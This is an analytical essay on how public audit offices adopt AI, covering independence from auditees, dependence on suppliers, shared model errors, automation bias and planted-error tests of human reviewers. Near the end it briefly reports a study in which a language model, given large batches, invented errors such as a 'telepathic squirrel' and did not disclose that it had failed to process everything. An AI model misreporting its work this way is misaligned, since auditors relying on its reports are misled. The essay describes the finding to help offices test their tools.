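In a similar case in India, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) launched an AI tool in September 2026 to translate its official documents and audit-related reports. According to IANS's *Govt launches AI-enabled document translation solution* (2026), the tool was developed by BHASHINI, a language technology division of the state-owned Digital India Corporation. The corporation comes under the electronics ministry, which the CAG audits. The tool is meant to meet the CAG's requirements on security and controlled access. Draft reports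 are among an audit office's most sensitive documents, so those requirements should cover engineers who open failed translations to see what went wrong.

Calling an AI system "sovereign" can obscure an audit office's dependence on the government it audits. In *Establishment of a Sovereign AI & Data Platform with Agentic AI Applications* (2026), the CAG of India asked companies in May whether they could build a platform that would keep all data, models and processing in India under institutional control. One hosting option is the cloud of the National Informatics Centre, which belongs to India's electronics ministry. Keeping data in India protects the CAG from foreign companies and governments, but not from an Indian ministry.

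An office that uses an auditee's platform should have a separate copy of the system, appoint its administrators and keep its logs. The agreement should require the host to give notice before it changes the model or suspends the service. The office also needs a second tool for audits of the host. For example, the European Court of Auditors could safely use a European Commission tool to translate published legislation, but it shouldn't use one to draft an observation about the Commission's spending on computers.

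### Following AI rules that an auditee wrote

ANAO follows the AI policy of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, a government body that it can audit. ANAO met the policy's mandatory requirements on the agency's timetable and classifies its own AI using the agency's system.

Most of this seems harmless, since naming a responsible official and publishing a statement about AI doesn't affect what auditors examine or conclude. It would be different if ANAO needed the agency's permission to use a tool, or had to reveal how it was using one. ANAO's accountable officials report high-risk uses, "including their intended application, risk assessment and sensitivities", but the statement doesn't name the recipient. Reporting to ANAO's own board would be fine, but an auditee could learn from reports to the agency that auditors were searching contracts for signs of fraud.

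Following an auditee's policy can also make that policy harder to criticise. If ANAO audits how departments apply the policy, it will measure them against rules it has accepted for itself. It may find departments that break the rules but be slower to notice when a rule is weak.

ANAO's main protection is its own AI policy, which the Auditor-General approved. This is a good structure as long as ANAO's policy prevails over any conflicting policy, and ANAO would do well to state publicly that it does.

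The GAO is in a stronger position because it belongs to the legislative branch. Its own board governs its use of AI, and it shares experience with other legislative agencies to avoid duplicating work. It still draws on the executive branch, since its strategy reflects federal guidance and its planned provenance records will follow standards from the National Archives, an agency the GAO can audit. But using these recordkeeping standards doesn't threaten its independence because they don't affect what the auditors conclude.

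An audit office in the legislative branch still faces some risks to its independence. The Mexico Declaration protects audit offices from interference by the legislature too, and the GAO sometimes audits other legislative agencies. A tool shared with one of those agencies would need the same precautions as a tool shared with a ministry.

An office in ANAO's position could voluntarily adopt the government's AI requirements and publish any exceptions. The most important exception would be that nobody outside the office may approve, inspect or receive details of AI use in an audit. If the government's policy is legally binding, the office should ask parliament to exempt audit work. It can't expect a similar exemption from a law such as the EU AI Act, but it can ask legislators to consider its independence when they draft such laws.

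### Depending on a supplier

Once an office has reorganised its work around a tool, the supplier might double the price, keep prompts for longer, or replace the model halfway through an audit. Public cases of suppliers using this power against an audit office are hard to find, but ordinary business decisions can cause problems even when the supplier means no harm.

Brazil's federal court of accounts, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), has had to adapt its AI assistant, ChatTCU, several times. According to the court's history of the tool (TCU, 2025), the first version, launched in March 2023, sent questions directly to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with no guarantee of confidentiality. In July the court moved to a model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, under a contract that guaranteed confidentiality. It changed models again in October and the following April. Since May 2025, ChatTCU has offered models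 through Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds.

The court built the application, controls its instructions and its search through case law, and keeps the records for auditing data on its own premises. But it rents the models, so it can't control what a supplier charges for an answer or when the supplier retires a model. Other bodies that adopt ChatTCU take on the same dependence, since the deployment guide by TCU (2025) lists cloud services and commercial models among the system's components.

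Offering several models is a good defence because the court can switch models without retraining staff on a new application. ANAO, by contrast, mainly uses suppliers' finished products and develops no AI systems of its own. Its checks on software updates offer limited protection with Copilot because Microsoft can change the models on its own servers without ANAO installing anything.

Contracts can reduce the risk. The GAO is preparing standard language to protect its data in all contracts for AI tools. An office should also ask for a limit on price rises, notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a model, and the right to take its prompts and logs elsewhere. Once a year, it could rerun a finished task on another supplier's model to find out how hard it would be to switch.

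The CAG's proposed platform is designed to make it easier for the office to leave a supplier. The office wants components it can replace separately, open technical standards and a way to lock a model's version. Shortlisted bidders would have to demonstrate an open model running without a third party's service.

However, the CAG could become dependent on the contractor instead. It wants bidders to propose an "AI Transformation Office" that would help draw up a five-year plan and identify and prioritise uses of AI. The contractor would then advise its own customer on how much more to buy. Auditors should make that decision themselves, even if they take technical advice.

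The main contractor may also have a conflict of interest. It must have average annual revenue of at least 15 billion rupees from IT and digital services, and a company of that size may well build systems for ministries too. None of the nine entry criteria covers such work. The CAG can still add a question about it, because the document is a market enquiry with provisional criteria and doesn't commit the office to a contract.

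### Sharing a model's mistakes with the auditee

When an auditor and a ministry reach the same result separately, their agreement is normally some evidence that the result is correct. If both used the same AI model, they may agree only because the model made the same mistake both times.

Suppose 1,000 claims without a certificate reach the insulation ministry, which uses a language model to screen claims. The model catches 800, and the ministry pays the other 200. The auditors then use the same model to look for payments without certificates. The model already missed these 200 claims once, so if it processes them the same way again, the auditors will find none of them, rather than the 160 that its earlier 80 per cent detection rate would suggest.

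In practice they would probably find some, because their instructions would differ and answers vary between runs. They could still be badly misled if they tested the tool on claims from before the ministry's screening, where it would again find 80 per cent. They need to test it on the payments themselves. A random sample of 500 of the 8,000 payments would contain about 12 of the 200 bad ones, and a person checking the sample by hand would soon notice if the model had missed nearly all of them.

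Auditors and the bodies they audit already share some AI tools. In Australia, ANAO and at least one government department use Copilot. Brazil's federal audit court, TCU, licenses ChatTCU's code free of charge. TCU says the recipients include ministries and federal universities, both of which it audits, and that it had shared the code with more than 160 public agencies by the time of version 7.0.

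A ministry that uses the same code as the court can connect it to a different model, but the code can still lead both institutions to make the same errors. When a user uploads a document, ChatTCU splits it into excerpts and gives the model those that seem most relevant. If the software tends to separate a table from the footnote that qualifies it, both the ministry and the court may get an answer that ignores the footnote.

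The court might also have to audit a failure in software it wrote. Under the Mexico Declaration, audit offices should not take part, or appear to take part, in managing the bodies they audit. Giving a ministry the code and letting it run the system seems compatible with this rule, but maintaining the system for the ministry would be much harder to defend.

There seems to be no published case of an audit office missing a problem because it used the same model as the auditee. That is only mildly reassuring, because neither side would have much reason to notice. At the opening meeting, the team should ask which models the auditee used to produce or check its records. It can then test those records another way, such as with a rule-based search or a larger sample checked by hand. A model from another supplier may also help, but only partly, because different models learn from much of the same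 text.

### Choosing where the model runs

An office has to weigh these threats together, because a system that removes one may worsen another. "In-house" can mean that the office built the application, the model or both.

| Arrangement | What the office can control | What remains outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise subscription, such as ANAO's Copilot | Staff access, contract terms and the choice of supplier | How the model behaves, and its price after the contract ends |
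| Shared public-sector system, such as the Commission tools the ECA may use | Whatever the agreement allows | Daily operation, which may be in an auditee's hands |
| Open model on the office's own machines, which the ECA is considering | Data, settings and the date of any change | How the developer trained the model |
| In-house application with rented models, such as ChatTCU | Search, instructions, records and the choice of model | The price, behaviour and lifespan of each model |
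| Model built for the office, such as the CAG's | Potentially the training material and the version | The builder's skill and continued support |

The ECA "will also consider" running models on site for automation and, where needed, strict confidentiality. It could then use the same model version throughout an audit, and no outside company would need to see the evidence. But the ECA would have to buy the hardware, fix faults and install security updates. Open models also tend to be less capable than the best commercial ones, so people might have to correct more errors. The ECA's language directorate also wants licences for commercial models and a complete move to the cloud.

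The CAG has gone further towards having its own model. In *CAG Makes Strategic Shift to Remote Auditing* (2025), CAG of India announced that it was developing a language model to give auditors access to decades of institutional knowledge. The second version was due to launch on 16 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *CAG to launch in-house LLM for auditors, boost efficiency in audits* (2026). The Indian Institute of Technology Madras built it exclusively for the CAG, using about 65,000 inspection reports as well as auditing standards and guidelines.

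The CAG's offices produce 20,000 to 25,000 inspection reports a year, according to News Arena's *CAG taps AI, machine learning to improve public auditing quality* (2026), so 65,000 reports is roughly three years' output. A model trained on those reports can learn what auditors have found before but may be less help with problems they never looked for.

Krishnan Sangaran Subramanian, a deputy comptroller and auditor general, told Business Standard that the model would assist with "preliminary groundwork" and would not conduct audits. He gave conflicting accounts of how it would receive data: one was that the office would upload financial statements for the model to analyse, and the other was that auditors could ask questions but not upload anything. Perhaps a central team will do the uploading, but the CAG needs to make this clear because it determines whose information the system will hold.

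The institute in Madras is a public body whose accounts the CAG of India audits, so even this model comes from an organisation the CAG audits. The conflict is much smaller than with a finance ministry, and the CAG could deal with it by using another tool for audits of the institute. Feedback needs more care, because a CAG office order calls for a team to send the institute regular comments on the model. An auditor who reports a wrong answer will often want to include the question and the document, so the team should remove audit information before sending the comments.

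For most offices, an enterprise subscription under their own contract is probably the best starting point, with an open model on a separate machine for the few audits that are too sensitive for a supplier's cloud. Building an application makes sense if the office has developers who will stay to maintain it. Training a model is hard to justify unless the office has first tried connecting an existing model to a good search tool for its reports, which would be cheaper and easier to update.

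### Judging other people's AI while using it

Audit offices also examine how governments use AI, and an auditee may reasonably ask whether the auditors' own controls would pass the same audit. The GAO has promised to hold itself to "the same high standards by which we hold audited agencies". Its strategy draws on the AI Accountability Framework it wrote for federal agencies and its internal control standards for the federal government.

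The GAO hasn't fully met that promise yet, as it still lacks thresholds for ending a use of AI. If it criticised a department for the same gap, the department could point this out. The criticism would still be correct, but members of Congress who disliked it would have an excuse to discuss the GAO instead of the department.

Avoiding AI until every control is perfect would create a different credibility problem, because auditors who have never used a language model may not know what to ask a ministry that relies on one. An audit office can reasonably judge others while its own controls are incomplete, provided it discloses the gaps and doesn't demand that auditees fix the same gaps faster than it does.

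The European Court of Auditors (ECA) wants to become better at auditing the AI systems of EU bodies, and it also plans to tell the Commission what it needs from the tools the two may share. ECA auditors might later have to judge a feature that their colleagues requested. The ECA should keep those colleagues off the audit and mention its own use of the tool in the audit report.

An office that audits AI could publish an assessment of itself against the criteria it uses in those audits, including the ones it fails. The GAO's Office of Internal Controls will periodically evaluate the agency's controls. This is useful, but an assessment by another country's audit office would be more convincing, because it is easy for an office to be generous when assessing itself.

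### Can a small office afford separate systems?

A small audit office may object that it can't afford all this. The CAG's proposed platform, which gives some idea of the cost of building everything, would serve up to 20,000 users at once, process more than 10 million documents a year and require a main contractor with at least 500 IT staff. An office with 40 auditors can't build anything similar, and a finance ministry may be offering it free use of the government's platform.

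Free software still costs money to use. The audit offices of Chile, Honduras and Mongolia have received ChatTCU's code, but they need people to adapt it, somewhere to run it and models to connect to it. If a small office's only developer leaves, a system built in-house could be harder to manage than a commercial one.

An audit office can be independent without owning the computers that run its AI. It could subscribe to a service, choosing the supplier, holding the contract and appointing the administrator itself. At an illustrative €30 per person a month, a subscription for 40 auditors would cost €14,400 a year. The office would still depend on a company, but the ministry would have no special access to the questions its auditors enter.

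Several small offices could also share a system. The ECA expects joint work with other institutions and audit offices to reduce costs and avoid duplication. Audit offices in different countries don't normally audit one another, so a system they run together avoids the main conflict of interest in using a ministry's platform. They would need to keep each country's data separate and agree on who pays when one leaves.

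The objection is therefore a good reason not to require every office to run its own model, but it doesn't justify putting audit evidence on a platform that an auditee controls. If the budget doesn't cover even a subscription, the auditor general should use the right to ask the legislature for money. Until the money arrives, staff can use the ministry's platform for published documents and do confidential work without AI.

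## Testing whether the safeguards work

Most of an office's AI safeguards rely on a person noticing a mistake, such as the auditor who compares a summary with the minutes or the quality reviewer who challenges a finding. The office can show that these people signed, but it can't tell from their signatures whether they would have noticed an error.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In the insulation audit, a reviewer might accept a false claim that a certificate is missing, or overlook a forged certificate because the tool labelled it "present".

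A rule requiring human review doesn't show that the review works. If a reviewer goes through 200 AI-written statements and changes none of them, the draft may have been perfect or the reviewer may have missed every error, and the working papers would look the same in both cases. Better models make review harder in one way, because reviewers get less practice at finding errors. A reviewer who sees errors regularly when one statement in 50 is wrong may go weeks without seeing one when the rate falls to one in 500.

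The EU AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to "remain aware" of automation bias, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. This is a modest requirement, since a reviewer who knows about the bias can still fall into it when tired. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher says that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

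### Experiments on people who check AI output

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. The researchers showed each teacher a student's exercise with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10, along with a list of which of the five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark, then asked them to give their own.

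In the harsh version, teachers who thought the mark came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from AI. In the researchers' regression, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by an estimated 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference.

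The error that teachers left uncorrected under both labels is more worrying than the difference between the labels. The original mark was three points out and the list made the right answer easy to work out, yet even teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague left nearly half of the error in place. If an office's reviewers are poor at checking AI output, they may also be poor at checking people's work.

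If auditors behave like these teachers, they would let an AI tool's unfair accusations stand more often than a colleague's. A survey about school marks is limited evidence for how auditors would behave. But deference to AI was strongest among younger, highly educated and tech-confident teachers. Auditors like them are probably the first to volunteer for an AI pilot, so the office shouldn't leave all the checking to them.

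The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An office can easily design a form that discourages corrections. If accepting a label takes one click and rejecting it requires a paragraph of explanation, some wrong labels will stay.

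*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026) studied 71 students on one US university course who tried to make an AI shopping assistant give harmful or misleading answers. They were "auditors" of an AI system, not of public accounts. Each spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI help. With help, the average share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent.

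The students relied heavily on the AI when it assessed the conversations and drafted their reports. It flagged a failure in 275 exchanges, and in 264 of them (96 per cent) the student recorded the same type of failure. The students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student said, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

Nobody independently checked whether the AI's assessments were right, so some of those drafts may not have needed editing. The students also counted only 51 of their 310 attempts as successful, so they seem to have rejected many of the AI's verdicts while keeping its categories. The study is better evidence about how people work with a finished draft than about how many errors they miss. Park and colleagues contrast these drafts with the AI's suggestions of what to try next, which still left students to choose and develop an approach. An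 audit office could similarly ask a tool for passages that may be relevant to a finding and leave the auditor to write the finding.

Research on professional auditors in private firms often finds the opposite problem. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, cite earlier work finding that auditors give less weight to contradictory evidence from an AI system than to the same evidence from a human specialist. *Coping with changing skill requirements* (2025) reports two experiments in which auditors who felt inadequate in digital skills discounted a specialist's advice more when the specialist had relied more on AI. Reminding them of their traditional audit skills reduced the effect. The participants were highly experienced, and most ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest areas, according to ICPAS (2026), an accountants'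 society.

AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors were less likely to follow up warning signs from a data test if they had played no part in developing it. This could matter a lot in an audit office where a central team builds the tools. A test of reviewers should therefore count the correct warnings they ignore as well as the wrong answers they accept.

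There seems to be no published experiment on public auditors checking AI-drafted findings, so an office can't look up how many errors its reviewers will miss.

Some remedies look promising. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of people who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, against 81.6 per cent of those who hadn't. These figures don't show how many errors they corrected. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people like such methods less than easier ones, so an office that chooses its review method by staff preference may well choose the weaker one.

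### Reports in which review failed

No audit office seems to have publicly reported that generative AI put an invented fact into one of its audit reports. This is only slightly reassuring, because offices publish little about their use of AI. The best-documented failure occurred in similar work, an assurance review that Deloitte Australia carried out for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). The review examined the IT system used to enforce welfare recipients' obligations.

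Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Correspondence released by DEWR (2025) shows that in August a journalist asked about several references that an academic had been unable to trace. Fortune (2025) identified the academic as Chris Rudge of Sydney University.

| Error | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| Two books that their supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, never wrote | Look for the titles in a library catalogue |
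| An apparently non-existent article attributed to Carolyn Adams | Open the journal at the cited page |
| A real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title and cited in support of software design principles | Read the article and compare it with the sentence it supports |
| A faulty summary of a court case, and an invented quotation from a judgment | Compare the summary with the court documents and search the judgment for the quoted words |

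In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that DEWR had approved an AI tool for analysing computer code. Just before finishing, the team also used AI to shorten the case summary and format the citations. These small publishing tasks seem low-risk, and an office that classified uses only by their apparent importance might have approved them with little scrutiny.

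The team had given the tool its full list of sources along with the draft citations. Comparing the references before and after formatting would have revealed any that the tool had added or changed. A program could do this in seconds, though it wouldn't catch a false reference already in the list.

All of Deloitte's team had received training that covered checking output against sources. According to the letter, a review of the output corrected some errors but missed others. In a separate apology, however, Deloitte accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Reviewers need a better method if they opened the sources and still missed the errors, but if they never opened them, the firm needs to enforce the method it has.

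DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587 and complained that nobody had told it AI had caused the errors. Deloitte stood by its findings and recommendations, and supplied a corrected report in September after a review directed by its chief risk officer. DEWR's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists another corrected version in February 2026, with no explanation of what had changed or whether AI was involved.

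Deloitte also faced allegations that its report for a Canadian provincial government cited AI-generated research (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 over fake citations. iAfrica reports that the minister thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without properly verifying them. Looking up each reference would probably have caught the errors in both documents.

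Invented references make up most of the known cases partly because outsiders can look them up. Nobody outside the office could discover that an AI summary of confidential board minutes had left out an official's warning. An office that learned only from published scandals would get good at checking references but could miss omissions like this one.

### Planting errors in a draft

An office can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them a draft with known errors. Auditors already test other people's systems this way. Ontario's auditor general used test conversations to examine AI note-taking software for healthcare professionals, and most of the systems recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to CP24 (2026). The auditors could detect this because they knew what the conversations contained.

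For the insulation audit, someone outside the team could copy a finished draft, check it thoroughly, and plant 20 errors in it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on scientific manuscripts, lists useful types of error, including a number that contradicts a table, a claim that goes beyond the results, and a reversed conclusion or trend. In the insulation draft, "35 missing certificates" might become "53", and "some inspectors were late" might become "inspectors were late". The office should also plant omissions, for example by deleting the official's warning from a summary. Reviewers then get the draft, the sources and their usual review time.

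Suppose reviewers catch 14 of the 20 errors, or 70 per cent. With so few errors, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from roughly 48 to 85 per cent using the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The office can conclude that its reviewers probably catch about half of such errors or more, but it can't tell whether they are mediocre or rather good. If it ran five such tests and reviewers caught 70 errors out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60 to 78 per cent.

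The office can then estimate how many errors reviewers will miss in real work. If a draft has 200 AI-written statements and 2 per cent are wrong, it contains 4 errors. Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of errors would miss 1.2 of them on average. At the low and high ends of the interval for the catch rate, they would miss about 2.1 and 0.6.

If the four errors are equally hard to find and reviewers catch or miss each one independently, the chance of catching all four is 0.7 to the power of 4, or 24 per cent. About three in four such drafts would therefore still contain at least one error after this review, and the average would be 1.2 errors per draft. A second reviewer would catch some of the remaining errors, but probably fewer than 70 per cent of them, because errors that survive the first review tend to be harder to find.

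The overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. The reviewers might have caught 13 of 14 wrong statements but only 1 of 6 omissions. They would then need to spend more time reading the sources, as more practice at tracing statements would help little.

Tests with planted errors will probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because 20 errors in 200 statements is five times the rate in the real draft, and people look harder when they suspect a test. The office can reduce the effect of suspicion by telling staff that tests will happen during the year, but not when. It should also include some drafts without planted errors and count the correct statements that reviewers wrongly change, because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

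The test copy must never get into a live audit file, because reviewers could miss the planted error and the office could embarrass itself by publishing it. Managers should also keep the results out of individual appraisals, at least at first. They need to know where the process fails, and frightened staff will find ways to pass the test.

### Other ways to test review

In a blind second review, two people check the same real draft without seeing each other's comments. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Together they have found 14. The first reviewer found 8 of the second's 10 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 80 per cent. If that rate applies to the whole draft, the first reviewer's 12 errors imply a total of 15, so about one remains. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the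 same errors, which may well happen with AI-written text because both can overlook an error in a smooth sentence.

An office also needs to know how many mistakes its auditors make without AI. It could take several finished audits, randomly assign auditors to summarise parts of the files with or without the tool, and have someone else count the errors, omissions and hours. If unaided summaries contain 3 errors per 200 statements and AI-assisted ones contain 1.2 after review, the office should probably keep the tool, even though reviewers miss some errors. If unaided summaries contain only 0.5 errors per 200 statements, the tool would be worth keeping only if the time it saves outweighs the extra errors.

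Inspecting finished files is the most direct way to find mistakes that everyone missed. Six months after publication, an auditor who didn't work on the audit could draw statements at random, trace them to their sources and record every error. The auditor should also read some sources to look for omissions. Logs can show whether the original reviewer spent enough time checking. Tracing 60 statements should take about three hours, so if the reviewer had the sources open for only ten minutes, the review was inadequate even if every statement is correct.

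Reviewers from another audit office have less reason to be lenient. They could prepare the planted errors, inspect a sample of files and check whether managers acted on earlier results. If they need legal permission to see confidential evidence, they could test the host office's reviewers on published audits instead. They should also ask which AI model the host office uses, because if their own office uses the same one, they may have got used to its faults.

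AI review costs much less than staff review, but an office should give an AI reviewer the same planted-error test as its staff. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents and asked a language model to find them. It found 50 per cent in single documents and 60 per cent in small batches, but only 2.8 per cent in large batches. Instead of reporting that it had failed to process everything, it invented errors, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents. Other models may do better. Parekh and colleagues recommend limiting the batch size and mechanically checking each reported error against the source.

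### What the GAO and ANAO plan to measure

The GAO plans to review its AI use through performance evaluations, compliance reviews, privacy and security assessments, and audits of internal controls. It will also track incidents and analyse their causes. Its performance indicators include process efficiency, risk-mitigation outcomes and user experience.

These plans are sensible, but none of the named indicators directly measures how many AI errors a reviewer catches. User experience could even be misleading, because people tend to dislike the methods that make them think harder. The GAO will have a good opportunity to add a catch rate when it develops its metrics before the 2027 update.

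The ANAO's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* commits the office to recording staff feedback and the outcomes of its AI uses in its register, and to using both to judge benefits, risks and effectiveness. Staff can raise concerns through existing management processes, and training in AI fundamentals is mandatory.

Neither office appears to have published results showing how many AI errors reviewers caught, how many they missed, or whether accuracy improved after training. If the offices do publish incident counts, a low count doesn't necessarily mean there were few errors, because incidents are logged only when someone notices them. An office with excellent reviewers might report 40 errors in a year while one with careless reviewers reports two. The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch would help readers tell the two offices apart.

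### What a small office can afford

A planted-error test doesn't need special software. One auditor might spend a day preparing the draft, three reviewers might each spend half a day checking a third of it, and someone else might spend half a day scoring the results, for a total of three working days. Two tests a year would take six of the roughly 8,000 working days in an office with 40 auditors. Inspecting 50 statements from finished files, at three minutes each, would take another two and a half hours.

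Comparisons with unaided work take more time because people have to do the same task twice. A small office could make them only for its most common use of AI, or only when it adopts a new tool. It should be cautious about drawing conclusions from small differences, because with six auditors in each group, one careless person could easily determine the result.

Small offices could also share tests. A set of published audits with planted errors would contain no confidential evidence, so one office could prepare it for several offices to use. They would have to replace it regularly, since the answers would spread.

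IDI may be able to help develop a shared test of human review through its *AI & Tech in Audit* challenge, in which 15 teams of auditors and technology specialists, 75 people in all, are due to build prototypes between October 2026 and February 2027. The test would suit the quality management track, one of ten, which includes monitoring. However, it is less exciting than a new tool and might not win the award. From 2027, IDI will help selected offices in developing countries adapt the prototypes.

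If an office can run only one test, it should probably inspect finished files. Inspection may improve real reports as well as measure them, and ISSAI 140 already requires monitoring as part of the quality system.

### Whether heavy AI use erodes reviewers' skills

A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors today may catch fewer in five years. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while weakening their skill at it. Auditors learn what a bad certificate looks like by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. If a tool reads them instead, the auditor sees only the odd cases and may have little sense of what is normal.

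Holmstrom and Peters predict that generative AI also reduces auditors' motivation, because they have less control over the work and learn less from doing it. They expect the effect to carry over into later tasks that auditors do without AI. Their paper proposes two experiments to test this, one with junior auditors and one with more senior ones, but contains no results. In both, participants would either complete a task on loan losses themselves or prompt AI to do it. Even if the prediction holds, a single session would be weak evidence of how auditors' skills change over several years.

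Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied how audit firms deal with loss of skill, complacency and an "illusion of competence", where people mistake the tool's ability for their own. They observed that firms were prepared to manage these risks by controlling how they introduce AI and training junior auditors. But the study was qualitative and did not measure these problems.

Auditors can lose a skill without much harm only if they no longer need it. Few can now add a long column of figures as reliably as their predecessors, which does little harm because spreadsheets do it correctly. But an auditor who checks an AI summary of a contract still has to understand contracts, and a trainee who has only ever read summaries may not.

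An office can look for this kind of decline by giving auditors a short file each year, asking them to find the problems without AI, and comparing the scores over time. The exercises need to be equally difficult, and the office should compare each person with their own earlier results, since those who choose to use AI heavily may have been different from the start. If scores fall, the office could have everyone do part of each audit without AI. This would use up some of the time that AI saves, and staff would no doubt complain, which an office will have trouble answering if it has never run the exercise.
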